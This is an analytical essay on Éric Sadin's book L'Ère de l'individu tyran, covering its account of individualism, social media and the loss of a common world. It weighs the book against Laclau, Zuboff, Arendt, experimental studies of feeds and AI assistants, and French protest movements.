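# Éric Sadin's L'Ère de l'individu tyran: digital technology and the end of a common world

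## The tyrant individual: the book and its central idea

*L'Ère de l'individu tyran: la fin d'un monde commun* ("The Age of the Tyrant Individual: The End of a Common World") is an essay by the French writer and philosopher Éric Sadin, published by Grasset in Paris in 2020. Sadin attributes the anger and distrust that marked public life in the 2010s to a change in individuals themselves. He argues that decades of broken political promises had left many people bitter, and that phones and social networks then gave them a feeling of power, and they stopped accepting any authority except their own experience. Sadin calls such a person the *individu tyran*, or tyrant individual.

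By then, Sadin had worked on digital technology for about twenty years. He edited *éc/artS*, a journal of art and new technologies, from 1999 to 2003, according to HKW's *Éric Sadin* (2019), a profile from the Berlin arts centre. His critical books began with *Surveillance globale* in 2009 and included *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013), which won a French prize for essays on digital matters, *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) and a book on artificial intelligence in 2018. *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin* (Pizarro Contreras, 2021) identifies two main ideas in this work. The first is that Silicon Valley exports a worldview, "technoliberalism", in which companies turn even the smallest human gesture into something to sell. The second is that artificial intelligence has become a power that pronounces what is true and tells people what to do. These books concerned systems and the firms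 behind them, but in an interview with Ríos (2022) for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, Sadin described the 2020 book as a reversal of the lens, because he now wanted to know what constant use of the technology does to people's minds.

The book has an introduction, five parts and a conclusion. Part one is a history of liberal individualism. Part two covers the internet and the mobile phone, and part three discusses Facebook, Twitter and Instagram in turn. Part four, "The Tables of My Law", is about politics and the decay of shared authority, and part five is about forms of violence that their perpetrators regard as legitimate. Sadin proposes a "politics of testimony" in the conclusion. Caja Negra, a Buenos Aires publisher, published Margarita Martínez's Spanish translation, *La era del individuo tirano*, in 2022, and most of the interviews in which Sadin explains the book date from that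 year.

### What the term means

On page 39 of the French edition, Sadin defines the age of the tyrant individual as a new condition of civilisation in which every common foundation gradually disappears, leaving "un fourmillement d'êtres épars", a swarm of scattered beings. Each of them, he writes, now believes that he or she is "l'unique source normative de référence", the only source of norms, and holds a dominant position. The Quebec scholar Maxime Ouellet quotes the passage at length in *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin* (2023).

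The tyrant individual holds two separate beliefs. The first is that their own experience determines what is true and fair, and the second is that they should come before the rest of society. Someone living alone could hold the first belief without affecting anyone else. Sadin does not suppose that holding these beliefs gives a person a tyrant's power. But as the beliefs spread, the "common world" disappears. Sadin described this world to Olivera Mazzini (2022), of the Uruguayan weekly *Brecha*, as the shared principles and representations that turn a crowd into a society.

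A Portuguese translation of de las Heras's (2022) interview for the Spanish magazine *Ethic* gives a misleading version of the definition, in which the members of the swarm feel so deceived that they cannot trust their own perception. Sadin's point is the opposite. In the interview with Ríos, they feel so deceived that they trust only their own perception, which agrees with the book.

### Assange and Zuckerberg

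Sadin opens with a passage titled "David and Goliath", about two men who became famous in the same season. On 28 November 2010, *Le Monde*, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel* and *El País* published secret American documents from WikiLeaks, the site founded by the Australian programmer Julian Assange. When governments tried to shut the site down, more than two thousand copies appeared elsewhere. *Le Monde* named Assange its person of the year, and Mark Zuckerberg, the 26-year-old founder of Facebook, received a similar honour in the United States. Assange had shown that one person could embarrass the world's most powerful state, and Zuckerberg was giving everyone a way to speak in public. Sadin sees the two men as a sign that everyone would soon be offered unprecedented powers.

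Sadin gets several details wrong. The November release consisted of diplomatic cables; the military files on Afghanistan and Iraq had come out in July and October. Sweden, not the United States, sought Assange's extradition in 2010. *Time* chose Zuckerberg, but Sadin names *The New York Times* and a "Times Magazine". These errors do little harm to the argument. A bigger problem is that Assange did not act alone. He needed a source inside the American army, and five of the most established newspapers in the world to sort the documents and vouch for them. His case is poor evidence that lone individuals had become powerful, but better evidence of what people had begun to believe about them, which is mostly how Sadin uses it.

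He then reviews the decade that followed: Brexit, the election of Donald Trump, the Islamic State's caliphate, a wave of conspiracy theories and a newly outspoken antisemitism. Commentators cited many causes, including inequality, the 2008 crash, migration and ecological disaster. Sadin accepts that all of these fed distrust, but complains that nobody can say how much each one counted or how they fit together. He is even more critical of talk of a return to the 1930s. He proposes looking at the people themselves instead of treating the events as something that happened to them from outside.

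### From a promise to a grievance

Liberal individualism, which Sadin traces to the English philosopher John Locke, is the doctrine that free individuals pursuing their own ends will also serve the general interest. Matilla and Horcajo (2025) point out in *Comentario a Eric Sadin* that, in Sadin's reading of Locke, people can govern themselves by their own conscience, but they do so within a body of values and feelings that they share with others. Sadin considers the original aspiration noble, but argues that when the industrial powers of the nineteenth century put it into practice, they produced scandalous inequality, degrading work and chronic poverty. Most people, he says, felt the gap between what they had been told and how they lived.

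After 1945 the liberal democracies renewed the promise on better terms. Growth would benefit everyone, and governments built public services and social insurance to ensure it did. People learned to seek fulfilment in what they could buy and, in Sadin's view, lost interest in running their common affairs. During the crisis of the 1970s, companies moved factories abroad and dismissed workers in large numbers. Sadin treats this shock as a founding wound whose traces outlasted the generation that suffered it. The economist Friedrich Hayek blamed the crisis on redistribution, and Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan governed as if there were no alternative to the market. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, politicians renewed the promise again as a "social liberalism" that would tax private wealth fairly for the common good. By then, Sadin writes, people had almost completely lost trust in what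 politicians said.

In the same period, managers began to ask employees for creativity where they had once asked for obedience, which also let them blame the employee when results were bad. Sadin thinks people carried this outlook into their private lives. The heroes of the 1990s were the self-made entrepreneur and Gérard d'Aboville, who rowed across the Pacific alone in 1991, and magazines put chefs and even gardeners on their covers. A doctrine that had aimed to free everyone turned into a competition to stand out.

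Sadin told Olivera Mazzini that four events then sped up the break: the attacks of September 2001, the Iraq war and the stories governments told to justify it, the crash of 2008, and the spread of management methods that treated each worker as a stock of capital to improve. Three of these fit his account well, since in each, people with authority deceived or failed those who depended on them. The 2001 attacks fit less well because they involved no broken promise. They showed that a small group could shake the strongest state in the world, so they belong with the story of Assange.

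Sadin told Ríos that the car, the camping holiday and the video recorder had already helped post-war households to live as they pleased. The internet and the mobile phone, which arrived together in the late 1990s, also made people feel able to act on the world. So by about 2010 many people felt that they no longer belonged to themselves at work and in their finances, yet felt informed, mobile and free to pronounce on anything when they had a phone in their hands. Sadin calls this tension explosive, and his argument depends on both feelings. People who distrust every institution but feel helpless tend to give up, while people who feel powerful and have no grievance are contented customers. Someone who feels both betrayed and powerful has a motive to reject the common rules and, apparently, the means to do without them. In a passage that Occhuzzi quotes from the Spanish edition, Sadin writes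 that the self then becomes the first and usually the final source of truth.

Sadin calls the result a "totalitarianism of the multitude". In the French text that Ouellet quotes, it is "institué à la base", set up from below, by a multitude that speaks "le langage indistinct de Babel". Nobody at the top plans it, and it satisfies no ruling clan. The phrase is striking but not very exact. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century forced one doctrine on everybody, whereas Sadin describes a society with as many doctrines as people. Both destroy any space in which people who disagree can still reach an understanding. That is a serious loss, but "totalitarianism" also suggests a police force and a censor's office, which a multitude without a common will cannot run.

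### Narcissists, populists and egoists

Ouellet presents the tyrant as the successor of the narcissist whom the American historian Christopher Lasch described at the end of the 1970s. Lasch's narcissist withdrew from politics into private life to enjoy the goods of consumer society. The tyrant has found that these goods do not bring the promised enjoyment, and returns to public life for revenge, venting anger online to no practical effect. Sadin makes a similar distinction, writing that the networks let everyone imagine opposing the established powers, more than they created a crowd admiring itself in the mirror. He does not keep to this distinction, however. Later in the book, as Occhuzzi notes, he borrows from Freud and speaks of "pathological narcissism" in a person who feels injured and then listens only to his or her own law. The tyrant still differs from Lasch's narcissist in feeling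 injured and wanting redress as well as admiration.

The same point sets the tyrant apart from an ordinary selfish person. Someone who dodges a fare or cheats on taxes usually knows the rule and relies on everyone else to pay. Tyrant individuals deny that the rule binds them, because they believe the order behind it has wronged them. In an interview with Carmona (2022) for the Argentine magazine *Revista Ñ*, Sadin spoke of groups that press their own interests without even imagining a common framework, since they blame that framework for the damage. Because they justify their selfishness on moral grounds, reminding them of their duties will not answer their argument.

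Sadin told both Ríos and de las Heras that the word "populism" does not suit the 2010s, because it implies shared hopes and a strong leader whose promises the masses approve. He sees people who no longer believe in any collective project and who refuse to let anyone speak for them. In the book he uses this argument against Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, two theorists of populism, and denies that society divides into a "pure people" and a "corrupt elite". He argues that there are only those who are satisfied with the order of things and those who reject it, and that no programme could combine the second group's reasons for rejecting it.

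This is unfair to Laclau. The definition of populism as a contrast between a pure people and a corrupt elite comes from the political scientist Cas Mudde. Laclau argued that a "people" has no unity to begin with, and forms only when many different unmet demands gather behind a single name or slogan. He starts from the same scattered grievances as Sadin, but they disagree about whether such grievances can combine. The events of the 2010s give Laclau a good deal of support. The Brexit referendum and Trump's campaign each gathered millions of people with very different complaints behind one choice on a ballot. Sadin's own introduction mentions "populist" onslaughts and sudden passions for leaders who rely on invective. He dismissed these to Carmona as surface effects, but they changed governments. An essay in the French journal AOC (2025) suggests a way to keep both ideas by interpreting autocratic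 populisms as ways of channelling personal resentment. On that view, Sadin has described the voters whom populist leaders recruit, but was wrong to think that nobody could recruit them.

### Whether two centuries can explain one decade

Liberal individualism has been present for over two hundred years, so it cannot by itself explain a change that Sadin places around 2010. The change also occurred in countries that did not share a long disappointment with the doctrine. Sadin says that liberal individualism shaped the West in particular, yet his list of countries where "illiberal" governments came to power includes Turkey, India and the Philippines, as well as Hungary and Poland, which spent four decades under communist rule.

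The book's own chronology raises a second doubt. If trust in politicians had almost disappeared by the early 1990s, and people already put themselves before the common order, then much of the change came before Facebook and the smartphone. Disappointed people also behaved differently in earlier periods. The failures of the nineteenth century drove workers into unions and parties, which were very unlike a swarm of scattered beings.

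Complaints about individualism have a long history, which is a reason to be careful with any claim that the condition is new. Reviewing a French reissue of Lasch in *De l'individualisme à l'obsession narcissique*, Ruby (2007) called the book a kind of end-of-century admonition. In a passage that Lavoisier (2025) quotes in its notice for a recent book on democracy, the philosopher Jacques Rancière mocked the "refined elites" who think individuality is good for themselves but a disaster once everybody has it. This criticism only partly applies to Sadin, since he told Carmona that the rancour is often justified, and he blames the people who made the promises before he blames those who believed them.

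Sadin answers the problem of dates by arguing that the failures accumulated. He told de las Heras that liberal individualism is a myth its defenders repeatedly relaunched on fairer terms, always with the same result, and that each failure left people less willing to believe the next version. Personal technology then reached people who no longer believed, and turned their old grievance into a new condition. Sadin says he learned from Michel Foucault to write a genealogy, a history of how a present way of being took shape. As genealogy, the account is plausible, and it shows why the anger of the 2010s took the form of a complaint about betrayal. It is weaker as a causal explanation, because Sadin offers no measure of how a disappointment of 1975 reached somebody born in 1990, and he weighs his causes against one another no better than the commentators he criticises. The post-war decades also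 count against his claim that the result was always the same, since much of Western Europe did get rising wages and social protection for some thirty years.

The more modest claim that remains is that distrust was already widespread, and around 2010 distrustful people acquired technology that changed how they acted on it. In this version, history explains the grievance, while technology has to explain the timing, the spread to countries with very different pasts, and why angry people ended up isolated from one another when their great-grandparents had joined unions.

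## False power: how phones and platforms isolate their users

Sadin's case against technology begins before social networks, with the mobile phone and the early internet. People came to believe that using the new devices well would make them more independent and increase their human capital. Managers had already taught them to run their lives like a small firm, and now they could buy devices to help them do it. A few enthusiasts had larger hopes and expected online forums to free everybody, but Sadin told Ríos that nobody could seriously have believed this.

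### The "i", the "You" and the smartphone

Sadin devotes a chapter to the "i" in iMac, iPod and iPhone, which he takes as a sign of the self-made individual. The "You" of YouTube followed, and *Time* named "You" its person of the year for 2006. He told Carmona that the magazine was recognising each individual's enterprise as the force that now drove society. Brand names are weak evidence that people have changed. In its essay, *Time* also praised people for working together and mentioned Wikipedia, so the "You" on the cover was at least partly plural.

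The smartphone matters more to the argument. In Occhuzzi's account of the book, Sadin dates the change to 2007 and attributes it to constant connection, the touchscreen, and apps that people trust to guide their daily lives. Someone who can find a street, look up a symptom and reply to a minister on the same device has less need to ask anyone for help.

Over the same years, many people were losing control at work. Sadin reminded Olivera Mazzini of France Télécom, where managers set out to get rid of thousands of employees in the name of innovation and digital transformation, and about thirty employees killed themselves. He told Ríos that logistics workers receive signals that dictate their movements. Someone who follows instructions from a screen all day can therefore be the one giving the instructions in the evening. This contrast is the best point in this part of the argument, because it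 explains how a small convenience could feel like sovereignty. It also implies that people with the least control at work should be the most domineering online, which a survey could check. Sadin's own example of an inflated self on Twitter, Donald Trump, doesn't fit that prediction, because he had spent his career as the boss.

### Facebook and the capitalism of catharsis

Facebook took off in the late 2000s, when, according to Sadin, most people felt useless and invisible. It let them show themselves to others and get a thumbs-up in return. He thinks they soon came to depend on this approval. In passages that Occhuzzi quotes, he compares the need for it to a shot of heroin, and writes that an experience now seems too poor unless people share it as it happens. Because everyone can look up everyone else's score, users compete for reputation without saying so. He argues that people now draw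 self-esteem from presenting themselves well, rather than from their own efforts as they used to.

Sadin calls this business a "capitalism of catharsis", in which platforms make money by letting people vent their feelings and collect approval for doing so. Ouellet describes a loop in which users' angry posts keep the system they attack running, and the system sends back signals that they react to again. The word "catharsis" is a little misleading because it usually means a release that leaves a person calmer. Sadin is describing a relief that wears off quickly, and the business depends on this because calm people would close the app.

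### Twitter, feature by feature

*Twitter* (Sadin, 2022), a chapter from the book, reprinted in the magazine *Nueva Sociedad*, begins with Georges Perec, who wrote a novel without the letter "e". Perec belonged to Oulipo, a group of writers who thought strict rules could free the imagination. Jack Dorsey and his co-founders also set a strict rule when they launched Twitter in 2006, limiting messages to 140 characters. Sadin supposes they hoped for a kind of worldwide chorus, but they got mostly resentment and anger.

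He attributes this partly to timing. People still resented the Iraq war and harsh management, and in his view the French and Dutch governments had just ignored the 2005 votes against a European constitution. Many people wanted to state their grievances, and each part of Twitter's design rewarded them for it.

Facebook connections required both people to agree, but on Twitter anyone could *follow* anyone else and raise that person's follower count. Sadin sees a symbolic submission in the word "follower", but followers also feel suddenly close to a film star or a head of state. A *retweet*, which republishes someone's post on the user's own page, works almost like a countersignature. The person who wrote the post feels singled out and wants to feel that way again. Because a retweet commits the person who sends it, Twitter later copied Facebook's like as a weaker form of assent.

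The *mention*, an @ sign before a name, lets a spectator address Barack Obama or Rihanna as an equal. Sadin points out that celebrities leave much of their account to others and could never read all the messages. Users console themselves that a few followers saw the attempt, especially if they contradicted a politician, and come away with "la convicción embriagadora", the intoxicating conviction, of taking part in world affairs. With the *hashtag*, a # sign before a word, anyone can launch a cause, hope to draw a crowd, and feel for a moment like Che Guevara.

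The character limit leaves too little space to develop an argument, so users make assertions and compete to write the most striking line. Unlike a remark in conversation, which answers somebody, a post seems to come from nowhere, and this makes it look like a truth. Sadin compares a post and the replies around it to a page of the Talmud, where centuries of commentary surround a sacred text.

Sadin's analysis of Twitter is the most detailed in the book and mostly convincing, but he gives the company too much credit. He writes that Twitter introduced the hashtag, but Chris Messina, a user, proposed it in 2007 as a way to find a shared subject. Users were also typing @ to answer one another and "RT" to credit one another's words before the company built those functions in. So some of what Sadin treats as bait began as tools for conversation. The company's own contribution was to count the results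 and display them, and his argument would be stronger if he had directed it at those counters.

### Speech without action

Sadin subtitles the chapter "the triumph of speech over action". He takes his standard from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who recalled in *The Human Condition* that the Greeks considered only two activities political, action (*praxis*) and speech (*lexis*). In Sadin's reading, action comes first, in time and in moral importance. Speech then judges what people have done and prepares the next action. On Twitter, he thinks, speech leads only to more speech. His main example is the climate, which a great many people lament without acting on a comparable scale. They feel they have a good conscience and are on the right side ("del lado correcto"), while most of them stay on the margins.

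Arendt is an awkward source for Sadin's argument here. The sentence he quotes puts action and speech side by side, and she goes on to say that the Greeks ranked them equally and that finding the right words at the right moment is itself action. A public accusation or a call to strike can change a situation just by being made.

Sadin uses Arendt better when he turns to her idea that action and speech both depend on plurality, the presence of people who are equal but distinct. In a real assembly, members get fair turns to speak, judge one another's proposals and may adopt some of them. Twitter has no such procedure, so nobody has to listen and no discussion has to end in a decision. Sadin describes endless quarrels over "microideas" between people who shout as if from inside glass cages. He adds that they direct most of their complaints at politicians, as if only institutions could change anything.

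Carmona put two counterexamples to Sadin that many people regard as political movements built through social networks: the Arab Spring and Ni Una Menos ("Not One Woman Less"), the Argentine movement against the killing of women. Sadin said he had reservations. He agreed that the 2010s politicised people, but said this mostly took the form of a flood of words. In his view, people denounce the political and economic order and do not care that their posts are forgotten at once and make money for Silicon Valley.

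This answer repeats the thesis without addressing the cases. Egyptians occupied Tahrir Square in 2011 and Hosni Mubarak resigned. Argentine women filled the streets from 2015, and their movement fed the campaign that won legal abortion in 2020. Occhuzzi raises a similar objection to Sadin's own examples, noting that Tahrir was collectively organised and that even flat-earthers form groups and demonstrate in public.

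Sadin could have given a better reply from his Twitter chapter, where he accepts that connected people could agree, case by case, to act together, and regrets that they mostly just communicate. His claim is therefore about what most users do most of the time, and two movements cannot refute it. But he gives no figures to support that claim. He also conceded to Ríos that #MeToo had exposed an unjust and unspoken norm, which is a case of speech achieving something.

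### Instagram, Siri and collective isolation

Sadin thinks Instagram users treat their own lives as merchandise, styling them in public to make money from recommending things to their followers. Most users never earn anything this way, but they can still learn to see a holiday or a meal as material for posts. He told Olivera Mazzini that apps letting everyone rate everything looked democratic but turned more of life into a market. In a passage that Occhuzzi quotes, he writes that people now swipe through possible partners faster than they would choose trainers in a sale.

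Sadin told Olivera Mazzini that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is a technoliberal version of the ethics of care, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. Users form a trusting bond with a machine. Matilla and Horcajo attribute Siri's appeal to personalised help without the negativity that another person might bring. Unlike a friend, an assistant is never busy and doesn't disagree or ask for a favour in return.

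Sadin calls the result "collective isolation". People still live in society, but they feel that other people and shared rules are no longer indispensable. He admits that the phrase is an oxymoron, and he thinks the pandemic made the condition worse because screens became the main place where people met. Unlike lonely people, who miss others, people in collective isolation believe they can manage without them. Sadin's account of Facebook complicates this, since someone who craves likes needs other people, but as an audience that does not have to help or agree on anything.

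### The dispute with Zuboff

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, calls the platforms' business by a better-known name, surveillance capitalism. In Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), she defined it as "the unilateral claiming of private human experience as free raw material". Companies turn this experience into data about behaviour, use the data to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses.

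Sadin rejects the term "surveillance capitalism". He told de las Heras that surveillance means collecting information for disciplinary control, which only states do. In his view, digital companies want to become part of people's behaviour, usually with their consent, and guide their daily lives, not spy on them. He therefore prefers "capitalism of the administration of well-being". He also thinks that people who blame only the technology giants excuse themselves from their share of responsibility.

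Much of this disagreement is about a word. In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, Zuboff describes a shift from "monitoring" to "actuation", in which companies nudge and herd people towards profitable behaviour. She and Sadin therefore both think that the companies want to guide people as well as watch them.

Sadin's narrow definition does not fit his own examples either. A warehouse that directs its workers' movements exercises disciplinary control, and it is usually a private business. Zuboff gave the Gazette another case, reported by the news organisation ProPublica, in which breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea secretly sent data to health insurers, who could use it to justify paying less. Sadin (2009) had used the word more broadly in *Surveillance globale*. The book's summary includes people tracked as marketing targets among those under surveillance,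 and describes them as both victims and accomplices.

Zuboff and Sadin disagree about consent. Zuboff says Google understood from the start that users were unlikely to agree, so it made its methods undetectable. Sadin says people mostly do agree. Both can be right about different parts of the same transaction, because I can accept an app's directions home without agreeing to the sale of predictions based on the journey. Zuboff distinguishes the data a service needs from the surplus a company keeps for other purposes, and Sadin's "consent" covers only the first. Even that consent is weak when, as Zuboff says, parents have to use the same channels to get their children's homework.

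But secrecy cannot explain why people kept using these services after the scandals made the front pages, while Sadin's account of rewards can. His explanation of why users keep coming back fits fairly well with Zuboff's explanation of what the companies take. Zuboff describes the result as "empowerment inextricably layered with diminishment", which is close to Sadin's idea of false power.

### Experiments on feeds and assistants

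Some of Sadin's claims are testable. If a platform's design makes people hostile, a different design should make them less hostile. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) around the 2024 American election. Over six months, a browser extension changed their feeds in one of five ways, such as moving compassionate or curious posts up and insults down. A control group of 2,729 kept the normal feeds.

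Together, the changes reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. This is a small effect, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being or on empathy for the other side. Participants spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X. The result for X is a problem for the idea of a capitalism of catharsis, because it suggests that a platform can calm people a little without losing them.

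Stray and colleagues also review earlier experiments. Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts down in users' X feeds for ten days and narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. Moving such posts up had the opposite effect, according to *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025). However, Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in hostility between the parties. Experiments conducted with Meta on Facebook and Instagram also found no effect on polarisation. In one of them, researchers showed users fewer reshared posts, Facebook's closest equivalent to retweets. That result bears most directly on Sadin's analysis and does not support it.

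These experiments show that the order of posts can make people slightly more or less hostile. They test only part of what Sadin says about Twitter, because none of them removed follower counts, mentions or the character limit. They also measured hostility between parties, which requires a party loyalty that the tyrant individual lacks. If platforms are hardening political camps, that is different from scattering people into a swarm. An experiment on individuals also cannot show what happens when a whole society changes its habits together. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because people who post would adapt to it.

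The closest evidence for the claim about Siri comes from users of ChatGPT, which does far more than the Siri Sadin was writing about. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the control group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended.

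In about 8% of the written answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. This is very close to the mechanism Sadin describes, in which a helpful machine replaces small favours between people. It is also better evidence for collective isolation than the loneliness score, since people who feel self-sufficient may not feel lonely. But the effects are small, and in 42% of the answers people reported little or no change in their social life.

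One result counts against Sadin. At the follow-up, people who had gone two weeks without AI felt more competent and more autonomous than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. If assistants give people an illusion of power, losing them should have made people feel weaker. But the difference appeared only after they were free to use AI again, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey, so the result casts doubt on Sadin's argument without refuting it.

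## The loss of a common world and unrest in France

Sadin worries most about a political loss that happens between people, whereas experiments on feeds and chatbots measure changes in individuals. In part four he argues that tyrant individuals can no longer settle disputes with anyone else, and in part five he argues that this leads to violence and perhaps to a new kind of fascism.

### Private truths

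People can share a common world without agreeing. Sadin told Carmona that politics exists because interests diverge and people have to negotiate. In a passage Occhuzzi quotes, Sadin says trust within a society has two conditions. Those in power must promise, at least tacitly, to respect the social contract and make it as equal as they can. Everyone must also recognise their own limits and let other people and institutions make up for them, as a patient does with a doctor. He thinks both conditions are failing, because governments broke their promise and people with smartphones no longer notice their limits.

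Sadin calls the result an "implosive turn", a mass break between individuals and the collective order, and he thinks the principle of authority collapses with it. His example is the state school, where some parents and pupils reject lessons in biology, physics or archaeology. They object that science offers only relative truths, which they are free to decline. Religious families were already fighting the teaching of evolution when Tennessee banned it in 1925, but their objection was different, because they thought scripture was true for everybody. Sadin asserts that refusals of the newer kind are multiplying, but he doesn't count them.

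Sadin told Olivera Mazzini that talk of "post-truth" and "fake news" was a panicked reaction to the loss of familiar reference points. He prefers to say that truth has become atomised, because each person relies on their own experience, which a collective memory of injustice and deceit has already coloured. If he is right, fact-checking will do little, because correcting a false report does not change the conviction that journalists lie. But "atomised" goes too far, because people who reject the official account of vaccines or of 11 September still share a common world, though a smaller one. They mostly repeat the same few stories from the same few channels.

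### Authoritarian particularisms

Without shared facts, an injured group cannot prove its case to outsiders, and its own suffering becomes the only evidence it accepts. Sadin uses the term "authoritarian particularisms" for groups or persons who then insist that their grievance be treated as law. In the French text that Ouellet quotes, they "font sécession plutôt que société" (secede instead of forming a society). Sadin gave ethnic, gender and social groups as examples to Carmona.

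Sadin's most disputed claims concern the current enthusiasm for postcolonial studies, the scholarship on what colonial rule left behind. According to Ouellet, he thinks this refusal explains that enthusiasm. He sees "une haine de l'ordre majoritaire", a hatred of the majority order, in people who may have given up for good on that order to correct injustices. He does not join the neoconservatives who call the enthusiasm anti-white racism.

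This describes some activists but fits the tradition as a whole poorly. Aimé Césaire, the Martinican poet whom postcolonial scholars often cite, wrote in 1956 that he wanted a universal enriched by everything particular. French campaigners have also appealed to the majority's own parliament, which recognised the slave trade as a crime against humanity in 2001 and voted in 2020 to return looted objects to Benin. They would not have sought laws from that parliament if they had given up on the common order. Sadin could reply that he means a younger and angrier generation, but he would then have to show that the angry ones are typical.

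Sadin's remark about gender is harder to interpret. Ouellet quotes him as writing that something is a matter of "strict accomplissement individuel" (strictly individual fulfilment) and also feeds a flourishing industry. Ouellet applies these words to gender studies, but he had to change the verb from singular to plural to do so, and Sadin may have been writing about something narrower, such as medical transition. On either reading, Sadin overlooks what many of the people concerned ask for. Someone who wants to change the sex on their identity papers is asking the state and other people for recognition, which is a claim on the common world. The industry's profits don't discredit these people's needs either, since opticians also profit from meeting a real need.

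Sadin is more balanced about #MeToo, the online campaign against sexual abuse. He told Ríos that a healthy first phase gave way to denunciations of individuals, and crowds felt obliged to show compassion. He fears that a person's suffering will count as proof and replace the legal procedures that protect everyone from vendettas. This worry is fair when nobody investigates an accusation. But many women went public because employers or the police had ignored them, and public accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein led to criminal trials, which are the kind of legal procedure Sadin wants to protect.

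### Ungovernability, violence and fascism

Once enough people think like this, Sadin argues, a country enters "permanent ungovernability". The term means a stalemate, which doesn't require anyone to overthrow anything. Crowds don't trust the existing order and, as Matilla and Horcajo explain, have no other order to replace it with. Occhuzzi describes an inversion in which people at the bottom feel strong while those at the top are never secure. De las Heras quotes Sadin's statement in the book that the destructive phase of protest never gives way to a constructive one.

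"Permanent" is a prediction, and a decade of unrest is not enough to support it. Distrusted governments can still govern. In 2023 the French government raised the pension age to 64 despite months of strikes. But it had to force the reform through the National Assembly without a final vote, which gives Sadin some support.

The title of part five, "The Time of 'Legitimate Violence'", plays on the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly on legitimate violence. Sadin thinks people no longer recognise this monopoly because of the state's past faults and present failures. If the state has broken the contract, they feel released from it too. Matilla and Horcajo quote his line "Ahí donde no hay derechos, no hay deberes" (where there are no rights, there are no duties). They say that the people who commit the acts he has in mind want to take justice into their own hands in a situation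 that feels crushing. These people have no strategy or group behind them. Sadin puts "legitimate" in inverted commas because he is describing how the violence looks to the person who commits it.

This is the weakest step in the sequence. Millions of people resent the state but very few attack anyone, so something besides resentment must also be involved, and Sadin does not identify it. Homicide in France also fell substantially between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, when the new mentality was supposedly forming. He may still be right about insults, threats and assaults on officials, which are closer to the everyday tension he describes in his introduction.

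Sadin places "fascisme individuel atomisé" (atomised individual fascism) at the end of this sequence, and he thought it likely to emerge in the years after the coronavirus. As Occhuzzi quotes him, this fascism would come from a multitude of people who follow only their own creeds, formed mainly out of resentment, and who mean to get their share at any cost. No central power would force its ideology on bodies and minds. The law in force would matter less than the law of whoever felt most wronged.

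Historical fascism had a leader, a party, a cult of the nation and a state to conquer, and Sadin's version needs none of these. It leaves only vengefulness, which is dangerous but much older than fascism. Ouellet stretches the term further, to people who want to silence any speech that hurts them. Hannah Arendt, whom Sadin uses elsewhere, offers a better way to connect isolation with tyranny. She argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that totalitarian movements built their following from isolated people with no common interests. On her account, the swarm is an early stage, and the danger comes when somebody organises it. Sadin gets close to this when, in Matilla and Horcajo's summary, he describes new authoritarian figures who promise to give betrayed people back what they have lost. When Carmona asked him in 2022 whether his new fascism was arriving, he talked about ungovernability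 instead.

### Three French grievances

Sadin thinks people's sense of betrayal has a basis in real events. In the Twitter chapter he gives French examples from the 2000s, starting with the referendum of May 2005, in which about 55% of French voters rejected the proposed European constitution. His complaint that the government ignored the vote needs correcting, because France never ratified that constitution. The grievance dates from February 2008, when parliament approved the Lisbon Treaty, which kept much of the rejected text, without holding another referendum. Nicolas Sarkozy had announced this plan before he won the presidency in 2007, so he had some mandate for it. Many people who had voted no still concluded that their vote counted only when it matched what the government wanted.

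The second case is the drug company Servier, which Sadin accuses of paying for supposedly scientific reports to sell its products without regard for public health. Its best-known scandal concerned Mediator, a diabetes drug that doctors widely prescribed for weight loss and that Servier sold until 2009. The drug damaged heart valves, and estimates of the deaths range from several hundred to about two thousand. The third case is the wave of workplace suicides at France Télécom, where managers had wanted 22,000 people to leave. The chapter mentions the suicides without naming the company.

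In both cases, people trusted an institution with their health or their livelihood and it harmed them, which is good evidence that distrust can be reasonable. The cases also complicate the story that follows, because the common order did eventually recognise these injuries. A Paris court convicted France Télécom and several former executives of institutional harassment in December 2019, and another convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter in 2021. But recognition took about ten years, and people who wait that long have some excuse for looking elsewhere.

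### What Sadin says about the yellow vests

The yellow vests (*gilets jaunes*) were a French protest movement that began in November 2018 over a fuel tax. They organised largely through Facebook and occupied roundabouts in the high-visibility vests that French drivers must carry. They look like the obvious test of the book, but Sadin has few recorded remarks about them, and most of those come from one passage that Occhuzzi partly paraphrases and partly quotes. Sadin did not bring them up with Carmona, Ríos, de las Heras or Olivera Mazzini in 2022.

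In Occhuzzi's account, Sadin sees in the movement both a desire for a fairer social contract and a visceral hostility to every kind of power. Together they explain the sudden passion for the *référendum d'initiative citoyenne* (RIC), a referendum that citizens could trigger themselves, which Sadin describes as a wish for a "referendum on everything". He also credits the French with a rebellious spirit that runs from 1789 through the revolutions of 1830 and 1848 and the Paris Commune to May 1968. He writes that the French have never forgotten that a people can dethrone a king and cut off his head.

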